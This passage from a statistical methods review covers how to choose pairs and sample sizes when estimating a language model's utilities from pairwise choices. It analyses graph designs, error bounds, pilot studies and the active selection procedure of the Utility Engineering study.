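In the complete graph, each of the 45 pairs gets only two responses and has conductance 0.5. Each of the other eight outcomes also provides a two-step route between the pair, with conductance 0.25. The total conductance is 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.5, so every gap has variance 1/2.5 = 0.4, just over a quarter of the chain's average.

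### The same designs with outcomes spread out

The ranking changes if adjacent outcomes are one unit of log-odds apart, so that the model picks each over the next 73% of the time. The table also includes a design in which the researcher compares each outcome with the next two.

| Design | Pairs | Responses per pair | Average variance, nearly tied | Average variance, one unit apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
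| Chain in order of utility | 9 | 10 | 1.47 | 1.86 |
| Star centred on the fifth outcome | 9 | 10 | 0.72 | 6.74 |
| Each outcome with the next two | 17 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| Every pair | 45 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.14 |

The complete graph now does worse than the chain because it uses many responses on questions with predictable answers. A response comparing the top and bottom outcomes, which are nine units apart, gives about 1/2000 as much information as a response to an evenly matched pair. The 21 pairs that are more than three units apart take up 42 of the 90 responses but supply only 5% of the total weight. The star is affected most because some outcomes connect to the rest only through a lopsided pair. For example, the wire from the centre to the top outcome has resistance 15.

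These large-sample figures understate the star's error. The top outcome beats the centre 99.3% of the time, so it has a more than 90% chance of winning all ten responses, in which case its estimated utility is infinite.

The chain does well only if the researcher already knows the order of the outcomes. With the outcomes in random order, its expected average variance is 166. And even in the right order, comparing only adjacent outcomes isn't the best choice. Suppose the researcher measures a distance $D$ along the scale by a chain of comparisons that each span a gap $g$. There are $D/g$ links, which share $M$ responses, so the variance is

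$$\frac{D}{g}\cdot\frac{D/g}{M\,p(1-p)} = \frac{D^2}{M\,g^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

When the gaps between compared outcomes are wider, fewer links are needed to span the scale, but each response carries less information. The product $g^2p(1-p)$ is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where one outcome wins 92% of the time. Moderately lopsided pairs are therefore better than even pairs for measuring the length of the whole scale, though even pairs are best for measuring the gap between two particular outcomes of similar utility.

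### The second-smallest eigenvalue

Errors in fitted utilities have a pattern across outcomes. Write a pattern as a vector $v$ with one number per outcome, where the numbers sum to zero and their squares sum to one. The information about this pattern is

$$v^{\top}Lv = \sum_{\{x,y\}} w_{xy}(v_x - v_y)^2.$$

The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, $\lambda_2$, also called the spectral gap, is the smallest value that any such pattern can give. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to adding the same constant to every utility. $\lambda_2$ measures how well the answers constrain the least certain pattern, whose variance is $1/\lambda_2$. If the graph is disconnected, $\lambda_2$ is zero.

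For the ten nearly tied outcomes, $\lambda_2$ is 0.24 for the chain, 2.5 for the star and 5 for the complete graph. The least certain pattern of error in the chain is a gradual tilt, with utilities too high at one end and too low at the other. Neighbouring outcomes have almost the same error, so each measured gap looks about right. This pattern has a variance of 4.1, which is 62% of the total across all nine independent patterns.

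No gap can have a variance above $2/\lambda_2$. The largest variance equals this limit for the star and the complete graph, but for the chain the limit is 8.2 and the true maximum is 3.6. Chen therefore argues that resistances describe the error better than spectral gaps do. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) show that for a chain with a fixed, large number of responses per pair, an earlier bound based on a spectral gap grows as $N^2$, while their resistance bound grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. They also prove that no method can have a worst-case relative error below a constant times the square root of the average resistance divided by the number of responses per pair. Their method, which fits utilities to the observed log-odds of each pair by least squares, comes close to this lower bound. Chen points out that it fails with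 few responses, since a pair with 20 wins out of 20 has infinite log-odds.

### The bounds of Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues use the spectrum of the Laplacian to compare shapes of graph. They scale it differently, giving each pair a weight equal to its share of the $M$ responses, without the factor $p(1-p)$. Let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of this scaled Laplacian in increasing order. The expected total squared error of maximum likelihood, summed over outcomes, is at most

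$$C\,\frac{N}{\bar\lambda_2\,M},$$

and for any method there are utilities for which it is at least

$$\frac{c}{M}\,\max\Big\{N^2,\ \max_{2\le m\le N}\ \sum_{i=\lfloor 0.99m\rfloor}^{m}\frac{1}{\bar\lambda_i}\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is a fixed number, and $C$ depends on the choice model and the range of the utilities. The bounds assume that the researcher chose the pairs in advance, that the graph is connected and that the responses are independent. The utilities must sum to zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$ for a known $B$. The bounds also assume that all outcomes share one known noise level, so they cover Bradley–Terry and the Thurstonian model with equal variances, but not the Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome. The lower bound also requires a minimum number of responses, which is larger for poorly connected graphs.

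The scaled eigenvalues always sum to 2, so $\bar\lambda_2$ can't exceed $2/(N-1)$. The upper bound is therefore never smaller than order $N^2/M$, and the lower bound shows that no smaller order is possible. A graph is optimal, up to a constant, if $1/\bar\lambda_2$ grows only in proportion to $N$.

The table compares this ranking with the resistance calculation for 500 nearly tied outcomes at the same total number of responses. A barbell is two complete graphs joined by one pair. An expander is a sparse graph without bottlenecks, and a random regular graph of degree 3 or more is almost always an expander.

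| Shape | Order of the total squared error | Average variance relative to the complete graph |
|---|---|---:|
| Complete graph | $N^2/M$ | 1 |
| Expander (random regular, degree 10) | $N^2/M$ | 1.1 |
| Star | $N^2/M$ | 2.0 |
| Barbell | between $N^3/M$ and $N^4/M$ | 64 |
| Ring | between $N^3/M$ and $N^4/M$ | 84 |
| Chain | between $N^3/M$ and $N^4/M$ | 167 |

For a two-dimensional lattice, the bounds are too far apart to show whether it is optimal. Shah and colleagues also tested five graph shapes on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers judged the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. The results broadly agreed with the theory. The complete graph did best and the chain did worst.

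The star's place in this ranking needs a caveat, since it came last in the example with spread-out outcomes. The bounds describe how error grows with $N$ when the range of utilities is fixed, and the range affects them through $C$. Under Bradley–Terry, $C$ contains the factor $1/(4[p(1-p)]^2)$, where $p$ is the probability that an outcome at the top of the permitted range beats one at the bottom. This factor is 31 if $p$ is 90% and about 2,550 if it is 99%. The bounds can rule out chains and barbells, but they are little help in estimating how many responses a study needs when its outcomes range from mugs to asteroid impacts.

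### Clusters of outcomes by subject

Researchers often write outcomes one subject at a time, and may mostly compare outcomes within the same subject. Fang and colleagues note that much of the theory assumes every pair is equally likely to be queried, while real comparison networks often have clusters.

If the ten nearly tied outcomes are split into two groups of five, with every pair compared inside each group and only one pair compared across the groups, the 90 responses give 4.3 per pair. The gap between two outcomes in the same group then has a variance of 0.37, slightly lower than in the complete graph, but the gap between outcomes in different groups has an average variance of 1.53.

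The contrast can be hard to notice in a larger study, because most of the utilities look precise. Suppose a researcher has 50 gifts and 50 events, all nearly tied, and compares each outcome with ten random others in its own group, testing each pair 20 times. Gaps within a group have a variance of about 0.045. The table shows the variance of a typical gap between a gift and an event.

| Links between the groups | Variance of a gap between groups |
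|---|---:|
| One pair, 20 responses | 0.29 |
| One pair, 200 responses | 0.11 |
| Ten pairs, 20 responses each | 0.07 |

Averaging over many gifts and events doesn't remove the error of a single link between the groups, because every gap between a gift and an event includes that error. The order and gaps within each group remain reliable, but any statement that some gift is worth more than some event becomes unreliable, as does any exchange rate between the two kinds of good. With 20 responses, the link alone has a standard error of 0.45. At a slope of 0.5, an error of that size changes an exchange rate by a factor of 2.4.

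Ten links work better than ten times as many responses to one link because they spread the current over more outcomes in each group. Links are also more useful when they join outcomes the model values about equally. If the model prefers the event in a linked pair 99% of the time, the link's resistance rises from 0.2 to 5. When the model generally values one subject more than another, the useful links therefore join the best outcomes of the lower group to the worst outcomes of the higher one.

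Han and colleagues prove a general result for uneven designs of this kind. If the utilities stay within a fixed range and every pair, including pairs from different clusters, has a selection probability well above $(\ln N)^2/N$, the largest error in any gap tends to zero as $N$ grows. This holds no matter how much more often the researcher queries pairs within a cluster. The result applies to large $N$ and leaves its constants unspecified, so a researcher can't use it to calculate how many links 100 outcomes need.

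### Bands of near neighbours

The comparison graph is a band when a researcher puts the outcomes in a rough order and compares each only with those close to it. This can happen when the outcomes are increasing quantities, such as amounts of money, or when the researcher uses a preliminary rating to choose which outcomes to compare.

Suppose the researcher compares each of 500 outcomes with the five on either side, 20 times each, and the model is nearly indifferent within these pairs. The gaps that the researcher queried have an average variance of 0.04. Over longer distances, each place in the order adds a resistance of

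$$\frac{1}{5\,(1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2+5^2)} = \frac{1}{275},$$

where the first 5 is the weight of a pair. Outcomes 400 places apart therefore have a variance of about 1.5, or a standard error of 1.2 compared with 0.2 for neighbours. The fit gets the local order and the small gaps right, but the distance between the top and the bottom may be far off. The slopes used in exchange rates depend on exactly these long distances.

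Random pairs also have a drawback, because they are often lopsided. If the 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds, a random regular graph of degree 10 uses as many pairs as the band but gives neighbours a variance of roughly 0.13, three times the band's. For outcomes 400 places apart, it gives a variance of roughly 0.2, less than a seventh of the band's.

A wider band removes most of the difference. Chen shows that if each outcome is compared with those up to $r$ places away, the error of a gap is bounded by a multiple of

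$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{N}{r^2}+1\Big)\frac{1}{rn}},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses per pair, and the multiple includes a logarithm of $N$. Once $r$ reaches about $\sqrt{N}$, distant gaps are nearly as easy to estimate as close ones, up to a constant. For 500 outcomes this means 22 places on either side. In the nearly even case with 20 responses per pair, the variance is then about 0.009 for queried gaps and 0.03 for outcomes 400 places apart. If the researcher arranges the outcomes on a square grid by two attributes, the radius only has to reach about $\sqrt{\ln N}$, or 2.5 places.

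Chen proves this for maximum likelihood only when $rn$ exceeds a multiple of $N \ln N$. For fewer responses, Chen proposes fitting overlapping pieces of the graph and joining them. The assumption about utility gaps favours bands, though, because the error bound depends on the widest gap among the queried pairs rather than on the whole range of utilities. A band can therefore cover a very long scale as long as each comparison is fairly even.

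### Why random regular graphs are a strong fixed design

A researcher who knows nothing about the utilities in advance can't place a band or choose good links between clusters. For this situation, a result by Han and colleagues explains why equal degrees and random pairing work well. Take a graph in which every queried pair has weight 1. The resistance between $x$ and $y$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d_x}+\frac{1}{d_y}-\frac{2m}{d_xd_y}\ \le\ R_{xy}\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{d_x}+\frac{1}{d_y}\Big)-\frac{2m}{d_xd_y},$$

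where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the degrees and $m$ is 1 if the researcher compared the two outcomes directly and 0 otherwise. If $\lambda_2$ is large, the two sides nearly agree, so the degrees of two outcomes almost fix the variance of the gap between them, wherever they are in the graph.

For a given number of pairs, the sum of $1/d$ over all outcomes, where $d$ is an outcome's degree (its number of opponents), is smallest when every outcome has the same degree. Choosing pairs independently at random gives outcomes unequal degrees. With an average degree of 10, one or two outcomes out of 500 will have two opponents or fewer. The estimated utility gap between one of these and a typical outcome has about three times the variance of the gap between two typical outcomes.

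Random pairing makes $\lambda_2$ large. In a big random regular graph of degree $d$ it is almost always close to $d - 2\sqrt{d-1}$, which is 4 at degree 10. For two outcomes that the researcher didn't compare, the variance is then between 0.20 and 0.25. The average over all pairs is about

$$\frac{2(d-1)}{d(d-2)},$$

or 0.225. A band with ten opponents per outcome has almost the same degrees, but its $\lambda_2$ is close to zero, so the upper limit says nothing about its distant gaps.

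For a fixed total number of responses, the average variance at degree $d$ is $(d-1)/(d-2)$ times that of the complete graph. This ratio is 2 at degree 3 and 1.125 at degree 10. The complete graph also needs far more responses to cover every pair once, so Shah and colleagues recommend low-degree expanders for small samples.

These ratios apply when the outcomes are nearly tied. If 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds, a response to a random pair carries on average about a third as much information as a response to a tied pair, and less if the range is wider.

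## How many comparisons each outcome needs

A researcher who uses a random regular graph has to choose its degree and the number of responses per pair. A degree high enough to predict most choices correctly can be far too low to identify a model's ten highest-utility outcomes or calculate an exchange rate.

### What N log N comparisons can recover

Estimates of how many comparisons a ranking needs often start from $N \log N$, which comes from the theory of sorting. $N$ outcomes have $N!$ possible orders, and even an error-free answer is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders. Finding the order of 500 outcomes therefore takes at least $\log_2(500!)$, or 3,768, answers. Each answer involves two outcomes, so this is about 15 comparisons per outcome. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) proves the $N \log N$ rate with an entropy argument.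 The proof covers methods that choose each question based on earlier answers, even if they find the right order only a quarter of the time.

A random sample of pairs can't match this rate. If each answer shows only which outcome ranks higher, the researcher has to ask about every pair of outcomes that are adjacent in the ranking, because swapping the two changes no other answer. A random regular graph of degree 36 on 500 outcomes contains only about 7% of these adjacent pairs.

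When the model's answers vary, a researcher can also order two neighbours by how often each beats other outcomes, but this takes many responses. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) considers rankings that may misplace two outcomes only if the choice between them is within $\varepsilon$ of 50%. For a broad class of noisy choices, the worst case requires on the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

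responses, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With 500 outcomes and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this expression equals 1.8 million, before multiplying by a constant that the result leaves unspecified. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ alone contributes 400.

Recovering the exact order can be much harder still. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) ranks outcomes by counting their wins, and shows that a multiple of $N\log N/\Delta^2$ responses is enough, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average chance of winning between neighbours in the order. If the higher-ranked outcome of any pair wins with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, two neighbours have the same chance against every other outcome. Their averages then differ by only $2\gamma/N$, so the requirement grows as $N^3\log N/\gamma^2$.

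Fang and colleagues find that sparse ranking datasets in several fields contain roughly $N \log N$ comparisons. About that many random pairs are also enough to connect the graph, but not enough to make the errors in the fitted utilities small.

### How closeness limits the order

Under Bradley–Terry, outcomes that are close together are hard to order, and outcomes that are far apart provide little information about each other. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how these two effects combine when the utilities are roughly evenly spaced, with neighbours a distance $\beta$ apart. Let $\rho = nd/N$ be the average number of responses per pair, counting the pairs that nobody queried as zero, where $d$ is the degree and $n$ the number of responses per queried pair. If $\beta$ is at least of order $1/N$, the best achievable number of wrongly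 ordered pairs, divided by $N$, is of order

$$\begin{cases} e^{-c\rho\beta} & \text{if } \rho\beta > 1,\\[2pt] \min\{N,\ 1/\sqrt{\rho\beta}\} & \text{if } \rho\beta \le 1, \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. More responses therefore reduce the errors slowly until $\rho\beta$ reaches about 1, and quickly after that.

A study of 500 outcomes is likely to stay in the slow range. If the utilities are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds, $\beta$ is 0.02. At degree 36 with 20 responses per pair, $\rho$ is 1.44 and $\rho\beta$ is 0.03, so the formula gives about six wrongly ordered pairs per outcome, up to a constant. Raising $\rho\beta$ to 1 would take 50 responses for each of the 124,750 pairs, or 6.2 million in all. An exact ranking would take several times as many responses, because $\rho\beta$ must exceed a multiple of $\log N$.

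Most of an outcome's comparisons add little information about its rank, because most of its opponents are not close to it in utility. In this example, an outcome in the middle of the scale has about 100 others within one unit of log-odds, so at degree 36 it is compared with only about seven of them. Chen and colleagues reach the best rate by first dividing the outcomes into leagues of similar utility, then fitting each league from comparisons between outcomes with close utilities.

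### A planning rule for the utilities

Estimating utilities to within a set error has a simpler answer than recovering their order. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, show that the error in one fitted utility is approximately

$$\hat u_x - u_x \approx \frac{\sum_y (\bar k_{xy} - p_{xy})}{\sum_y p_{xy}(1-p_{xy})},$$

where the sums run over the opponents of $x$, $\bar k_{xy}$ is the observed share of responses that chose $x$ over $y$, and $p_{xy}$ is the true probability. The numerator measures how far $x$ did better than expected. The denominator is the Fisher information from one response to each pair, and it converts this surplus into units of utility.

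With $n$ responses per pair, each share has variance $p_{xy}(1-p_{xy})/n$. The numerator's variance is the sum of these, and dividing it by the square of the denominator gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_x) \approx \frac{1}{n\sum_y p_{xy}(1-p_{xy})}.$$

In a random regular graph, the sum has $d$ terms. If their average is $\bar I$, the variance is $1/(dn\bar I)$. The errors of two different outcomes are nearly independent, so the variance of a gap is the sum of two such terms:

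$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_x-\hat u_y) \approx \frac{2}{d\,n\,\bar I}.$$

The number of responses needed per outcome does not depend on how many outcomes there are. For a standard error of 0.1 with $\bar I = 0.2$, each outcome needs 1,000 responses, whether the list contains 100 outcomes or 1,000. Halving the standard error requires four times as many responses. The rule agrees with the $N^2/M$ rate that Shah and colleagues proved for the total squared error with $M$ responses. It also gives the constant that multiplies this rate, $1/(2\bar I)$, which is 2.5 when $\bar I = 0.2$. In their simulations, which used a Thurstonian model with a narrow range of utilities, the corresponding constants were between 0 and 9.

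The table applies the rule to 500 outcomes with 20 responses per pair. Degree 36 is about the average degree in the main experiments by Mazeika and colleagues. An average information of 0.2 corresponds to pairs where the model chooses one outcome about 72% of the time. Random pairs provide an average of 0.086 when the utilities are spread evenly over 10 units.

| Degree | Pairs | Responses | Standard error of a gap, $\bar I = 0.2$ | Standard error of a gap, $\bar I = 0.086$ |
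|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 36 | 9,000 | 180,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 500,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The sparseness of the graph adds about 12% to the variance at degree 10 and 3% at degree 36. The rule also understates errors for outcomes that are far apart when the utilities are spread out, because the informative responses come mostly from pairs with similar utilities. At degree 10, the rule gives a variance of 0.12 at every distance, while the resistance calculation gives about 0.2 for outcomes 400 places apart.

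Gao and colleagues prove their approximation for cases where pairs are chosen independently at random, utilities lie in a bounded range, and the average degree is well above $(\ln N)^{3/2}$. For 500 outcomes that expression is about 15, so the proof does not cover an average degree of 10. Han and colleagues add that the usual normal approximation can fail when degrees are severely unequal, even if the graph is highly connected. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome also needs more data than the rule suggests, because it has about twice as many parameters.

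A standard error gives the typical size of the error in a utility, and the largest of 500 errors will be about three times that size. A researcher who wants every utility to be within 0.1 of its true value therefore needs about ten times as many responses as one who wants a standard error of 0.1.

### The same fit judged by different aims

The next table shows the different kinds of mistakes that these standard errors produce. It again assumes 500 outcomes spread evenly over 10 units, 20 responses per pair and choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The last two rows show the factor by which an exchange rate changes when a gap is off by one standard error.

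| Consequence | Degree 10 | Degree 36 | Degree 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Outcomes of the top third (167) ranked below it | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong members in the top ten | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Change in an exchange rate, slope 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Change in an exchange rate, slope 0.1 | 30 | 6 | 3 |

Degree 10 is enough to predict which of two outcomes the model will usually choose, since the fitted utilities put fewer than 3% of pairs in the wrong order, and most of those pairs are close. It is also enough to compare the top third of the outcomes with the bottom third. The standard error of a predicted probability is at most a quarter of the standard error of the utility gap, so at most about 0.09 at degree 10 and 0.03 at degree 100.

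A list of the model's ten favourite outcomes is unreliable even at degree 100. Those ten outcomes span only 0.2 units, and outcomes at the end of the scale have fewer opponents of similar utility, which makes their errors larger. If a real model had a clear gap below its tenth favourite, a much lower degree would be enough to identify the top ten.

The factors in the table are too high for a study that estimates exchange rates by fitting a curve through several quantities of each good, because the fit averages out some of the error.

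### New pairs or more repeats

The planning rule depends only on the product $dn$, so 36 opponents with 20 responses each should be as good as 72 opponents with 10. This holds only if the choice model is exactly right. Chawla and colleagues found preference cycles, which show that the model is sometimes wrong.

Suppose that the true log-odds for each pair differ from the gap between the utilities by an amount specific to that pair. Perhaps the kayak does unusually well against the horse because both descriptions mention the outdoors. If these deviations are independent and have variance $\tau^2$, the log-odds measured for one pair differ from the gap with variance

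$$\tau^2 + \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. With $\tau = 0.5$, 20 repeats and $p(1-p) = 0.2$, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Doubling the repeats lowers it to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If the researcher instead uses the extra responses on a second pair that provides equally good evidence about the same utility, the average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.5/2 = 0.25. No number of repeats on the original pair could bring the variance below 0.25.

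For a gap between two utilities, the planning rule becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_x-\hat u_y) \approx \frac{2}{d}\left(\tau^2+\frac{1}{n\bar I}\right).$$

This version assumes all the queried pairs are similarly informative. The table shows what it implies for a fixed budget of 180,000 responses on 500 outcomes, with $\bar I = 0.2$.

| Responses per pair | Degree | Standard error, $\tau = 0$ | Standard error, $\tau = 0.5$ |
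|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 360 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Under these assumptions, comparing new pairs is never worse than repeating old ones, and it is better whenever $\tau$ is above zero. Gao and colleagues' approximation holds even with a single response per pair. For a language model, a more sensible minimum is two responses per pair, one in each order.

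One reason for more repeats is cost. Software can often process a prompt once and draw several replies from it, which makes another reply cheaper than another pair. If setting up a new pair costs as much as $r$ extra replies, the variance for a given total cost is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{r}{\tau^2\,\bar I}}.$$

In the example, this gives between four and five responses per pair when $r = 1$ and ten when $r = 5$. Twenty responses per pair is best only if adding a new pair takes as many resources as 20 responses. Repeats also let a researcher measure $\tau$, since a researcher can't tell from a single response whether a surprising choice was chance or a lasting feature of the pair.

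The advantage of new pairs depends on the deviations being unrelated. If the model undervalues money whenever the alternative is a human life, all comparisons between money and lives share the same deviation, so adding more of them doesn't average it out.

### The 2025 test of responses and temperature

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested how their fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the number of responses per prompt and with the sampling temperature, which they usually set to 1.0. The means from different temperatures correlated above 0.99 for both models. The number of responses made more difference, especially for GPT-4o. They also report that in preliminary experiments, going beyond 20 responses per pair had minimal impact on the utilities.

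The temperature result is less reassuring than it looks because correlation is unaffected by changes of scale. For a one-token answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of choosing A over B, so it roughly doubles all the utility gaps. The predicted probabilities could therefore change a lot while the correlation stayed near 1.

Two fits can also correlate highly when their errors are large enough to distort exchange rates. If the true utilities are spread evenly over 10 units, two fits with independent errors can correlate at 0.99 even though the standard error of a gap is 0.4. At a slope of 0.5, an error of that size changes an exchange rate by a factor of more than 2. And if two fits use the same pairs, they share the deviations specific to those pairs, so their correlation can't show whether new pairs would have changed the utilities.

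The test therefore supports using 20 responses per pair to get a stable overall ordering of outcomes for these two models. It doesn't show that this works better than collecting two responses each for ten times as many pairs. For newer models that answer more consistently, repeating the same comparison may add even less.

### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher who can see the model's token probabilities can remove the sampling error without repeats. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), which uses language models to judge the quality of texts, calculates the choice probability from the probabilities of the two answer tokens:

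$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}.$$

The share of sampled answers approaches this value as the number of samples grows, as long as the model answers with one of the two tokens.

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) treats this probability as a fractional win in the Bradley–Terry likelihood. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls this method soft Bradley–Terry.

In the example with $\tau = 0.5$, reading the probabilities removes the second 0.25 from the variance and leaves the 0.25 due to the pair's own deviation. Using the saved queries on new pairs helps more. With 180,000 queries, a researcher can compare 9,000 pairs at 20 samples each, or 90,000 pairs by reading the probabilities once in each order. The degree rises from 36 to 360, and the standard error of a gap falls from 0.17 to 0.04.

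The researcher still has to correct for the order of the options. *Who can we trust?* points out that, because of position bias, the probability that $x$ beats $y$ in one order and the probability that $y$ beats $x$ in the other may not add up to 1. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the model adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever outcome is Option A. The model then chooses $x$ with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.61, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. Averaging the two log-odds, 3 and −1, gives the true gap of 1. This correction works if the bias is a constant shift in log-odds, which the researcher can check by comparing the two orders across many pairs.

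Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the final token's probability depends on that reasoning. The probability of A may be near 1 after one chain of reasoning and near 0 after another. Such models still need several sampled chains for each pair, or more pairs with one or two chains each.

### Estimating the required degree with a pilot

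The planning rule needs values for $\bar I$ and $\tau$, which a researcher doesn't know before collecting data. A pilot study can estimate both. For example, the researcher can draw 60 of the 500 outcomes at random and ask the model about all 1,770 pairs among them. At 20 responses per pair, this takes 35,400 responses, about a fifth as many as a degree-36 study of the full list.

The first step is to fit utilities to all the pilot data and compare the observed wins with the fitted probabilities. For each pair, the researcher squares the difference between observed and expected wins and divides it by $np(1-p)$. If the choice model is right, the average is close to 1. With independent deviations, it is about

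$$1+(n-1)\,p(1-p)\,\tau^2,$$

or 1.95 in the running example.

The researcher then imitates a sparse study by drawing a random regular graph of degree 10 on the 60 outcomes and refitting the utilities to only the pairs in that graph. The error is the average squared difference between the new utility gaps and those from the complete data. Repeating this for many graphs and several degrees gives a curve of error against degree without any new queries.

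The raw curve falls too quickly, because the sparse fit and the complete fit share some of their data. At degree 59 the two fits are identical, so the measured error is zero even though the complete fit has errors of its own. Dividing the squared difference by $1-d/59$ approximately corrects for the shared data. The table shows the values to expect with a variance of 0.5 per pair.

| Degree in the pilot | Squared difference from the complete fit | Corrected variance of a gap |
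|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The corrected variance is close to $1/d$ here, so a standard error of 0.1 requires a degree of about 100 in the full study. Simulations by Shah and colleagues support applying such a curve to a longer list. In those simulations, the total squared error was inversely proportional to the number of responses, and the curves for different numbers of items converged after they divided the error by $N^2$. But the simulated choices followed the fitted model exactly, so they don't show how the curve behaves when real preferences depart from that model.

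The pilot outcomes must be a random selection from the whole list. If they all concern money, the pilot will probably underestimate both the spread of utilities and the deviations between subjects. The share of pairs in the wrong order carries over from the pilot to the full study, because it depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of utilities, but the accuracy of a top-ten list doesn't. Ten outcomes are a sixth of the pilot but only a fiftieth of the full list, where the outcomes near the cut-off have much closer utilities.

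## How language model studies select their pairs

A pilot study shows roughly how many pairs a researcher needs, but the researcher still has to choose them. A random regular graph is a good choice if all the pairs have to be fixed in advance. Several language model studies instead use active selection, which means fitting utilities to the first answers and using the fit to choose the next pairs. Later studies have replicated or borrowed the procedure in *Utility Engineering*.

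### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues start with a random regular graph of degree 2, which has 500 pairs for 500 outcomes. They query these pairs and fit a Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. Each later round has five steps, shown here with the default settings from the version published at the NeurIPS conference:

1. List every pair that has not yet been queried. For each one, compute the absolute difference between the two fitted means and the sum of the two degrees.
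2. Keep the pairs that are both in the lowest 10% of differences and in the lowest 20% of degree sums.
3. If too few pairs pass, multiply both percentages by 1.5 and filter again.
4. Draw 500 of the pairs that passed at random. If there are fewer than 500, add random pairs from the rest.
5. Query the new pairs and refit the model to all the data.

The first filter selects pairs whose answer the fit can't predict. If the kayak and the horse have nearly the same fitted mean, asking about them should be more informative than asking about the kayak and an asteroid impact. The second filter favours outcomes with few comparisons so far. An optional last step treats the fit's confident predictions as answers.

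### The size of the budget

The number of rounds is $2N\log_2 N$ divided by the batch size of 500, rounded down. For 500 outcomes, $2N\log_2 N$ is 8,965.8, which gives 17 rounds. The 500 starting pairs and 17 full batches would total 9,000 pairs, but Mazeika and colleagues report 8,965.

Most likely, the formula sets the total number of pairs and the last batch is cut short. Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. It used 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes to train a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The formula gives 6,373 pairs for 373 outcomes, and asking about each pair in both orders makes exactly 12,746 questions.

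The study's 8,965 pairs are 7.2% of the 124,750 possible pairs and give an average degree of 36. At 20 responses per pair, they require 179,300 responses from each language model. The table shows the formula's results for other lists.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Average degree | Responses at 20 per pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1,328 | 27% | 27 | 26,560 |
| 500 | 8,965 | 7.2% | 36 | 179,300 |
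| 1,000 | 19,931 | 4.0% | 40 | 398,620 |

The formula has the same $N \log N$ form as the sorting bound, and for 500 outcomes it gives 2.4 times as many pairs as error-free sorting needs. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the list adds 4 to the average degree. The number of responses that each outcome needs does not grow with the length of the list, so the budget is somewhat more generous for longer lists.

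### What the first 500 pairs determine

The starting pairs provide 500 choice probabilities to fit 998 free parameters. They also form a random graph of degree 2, which is a single ring only 8% of the time and otherwise splits into separate rings with no comparisons between them. The first selection therefore depends partly on the fitting program's starting values and on when it stops.

The separate cycles usually do little harm, because a typical program gives every cycle the same average utility, and the true averages of random cycles are usually similar. If the utilities are spread evenly over 10 units of log-odds, the average of 100 random outcomes typically differs from the overall average by about 0.3. The assumption of equal averages is much less accurate for a cycle of three or four outcomes, but such cycles are uncommon, and the first batch will usually connect them to the rest.

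A more important limitation is that two comparisons give little information about an outcome. Suppose the model always chooses the outcome that is higher in a fixed ranking. About a third of the outcomes then win both comparisons, a third lose both and a third win one, so the first fit puts them in roughly three groups. Every outcome also has degree 2, so all the degree sums are 4 and the second filter can't separate one pair from another. The first batch therefore mostly compares winners with winners and losers with losers, as in the second round of a Swiss-system chess tournament. Two outcomes from the same group are on average about 115 places apart in the ranking, compared with 167 for two chosen at random.

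The first batch is only slightly better targeted than a random one, but together with the starting pairs it makes up just 11% of the total, which limits the harm. A researcher who wants a more reliable start could begin at degree 4. The 1,000 starting pairs would then almost always connect the graph, and the researcher would lose only one round of active selection.

### Which pairs pass the filters

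In later rounds, the fit is more accurate and the first filter matters more. If 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 10 units and the fit ranks them roughly correctly, the closest 10% of pairs are those up to about 26 places apart. This limit rises to about 40 places by the end, as the rounds use up close pairs.

The procedure therefore produces a band, but it is wider than the 22 places that Chen's result suggests for estimating distant gaps well in a list of 500. The default of 10% happens to suit a list of this length.

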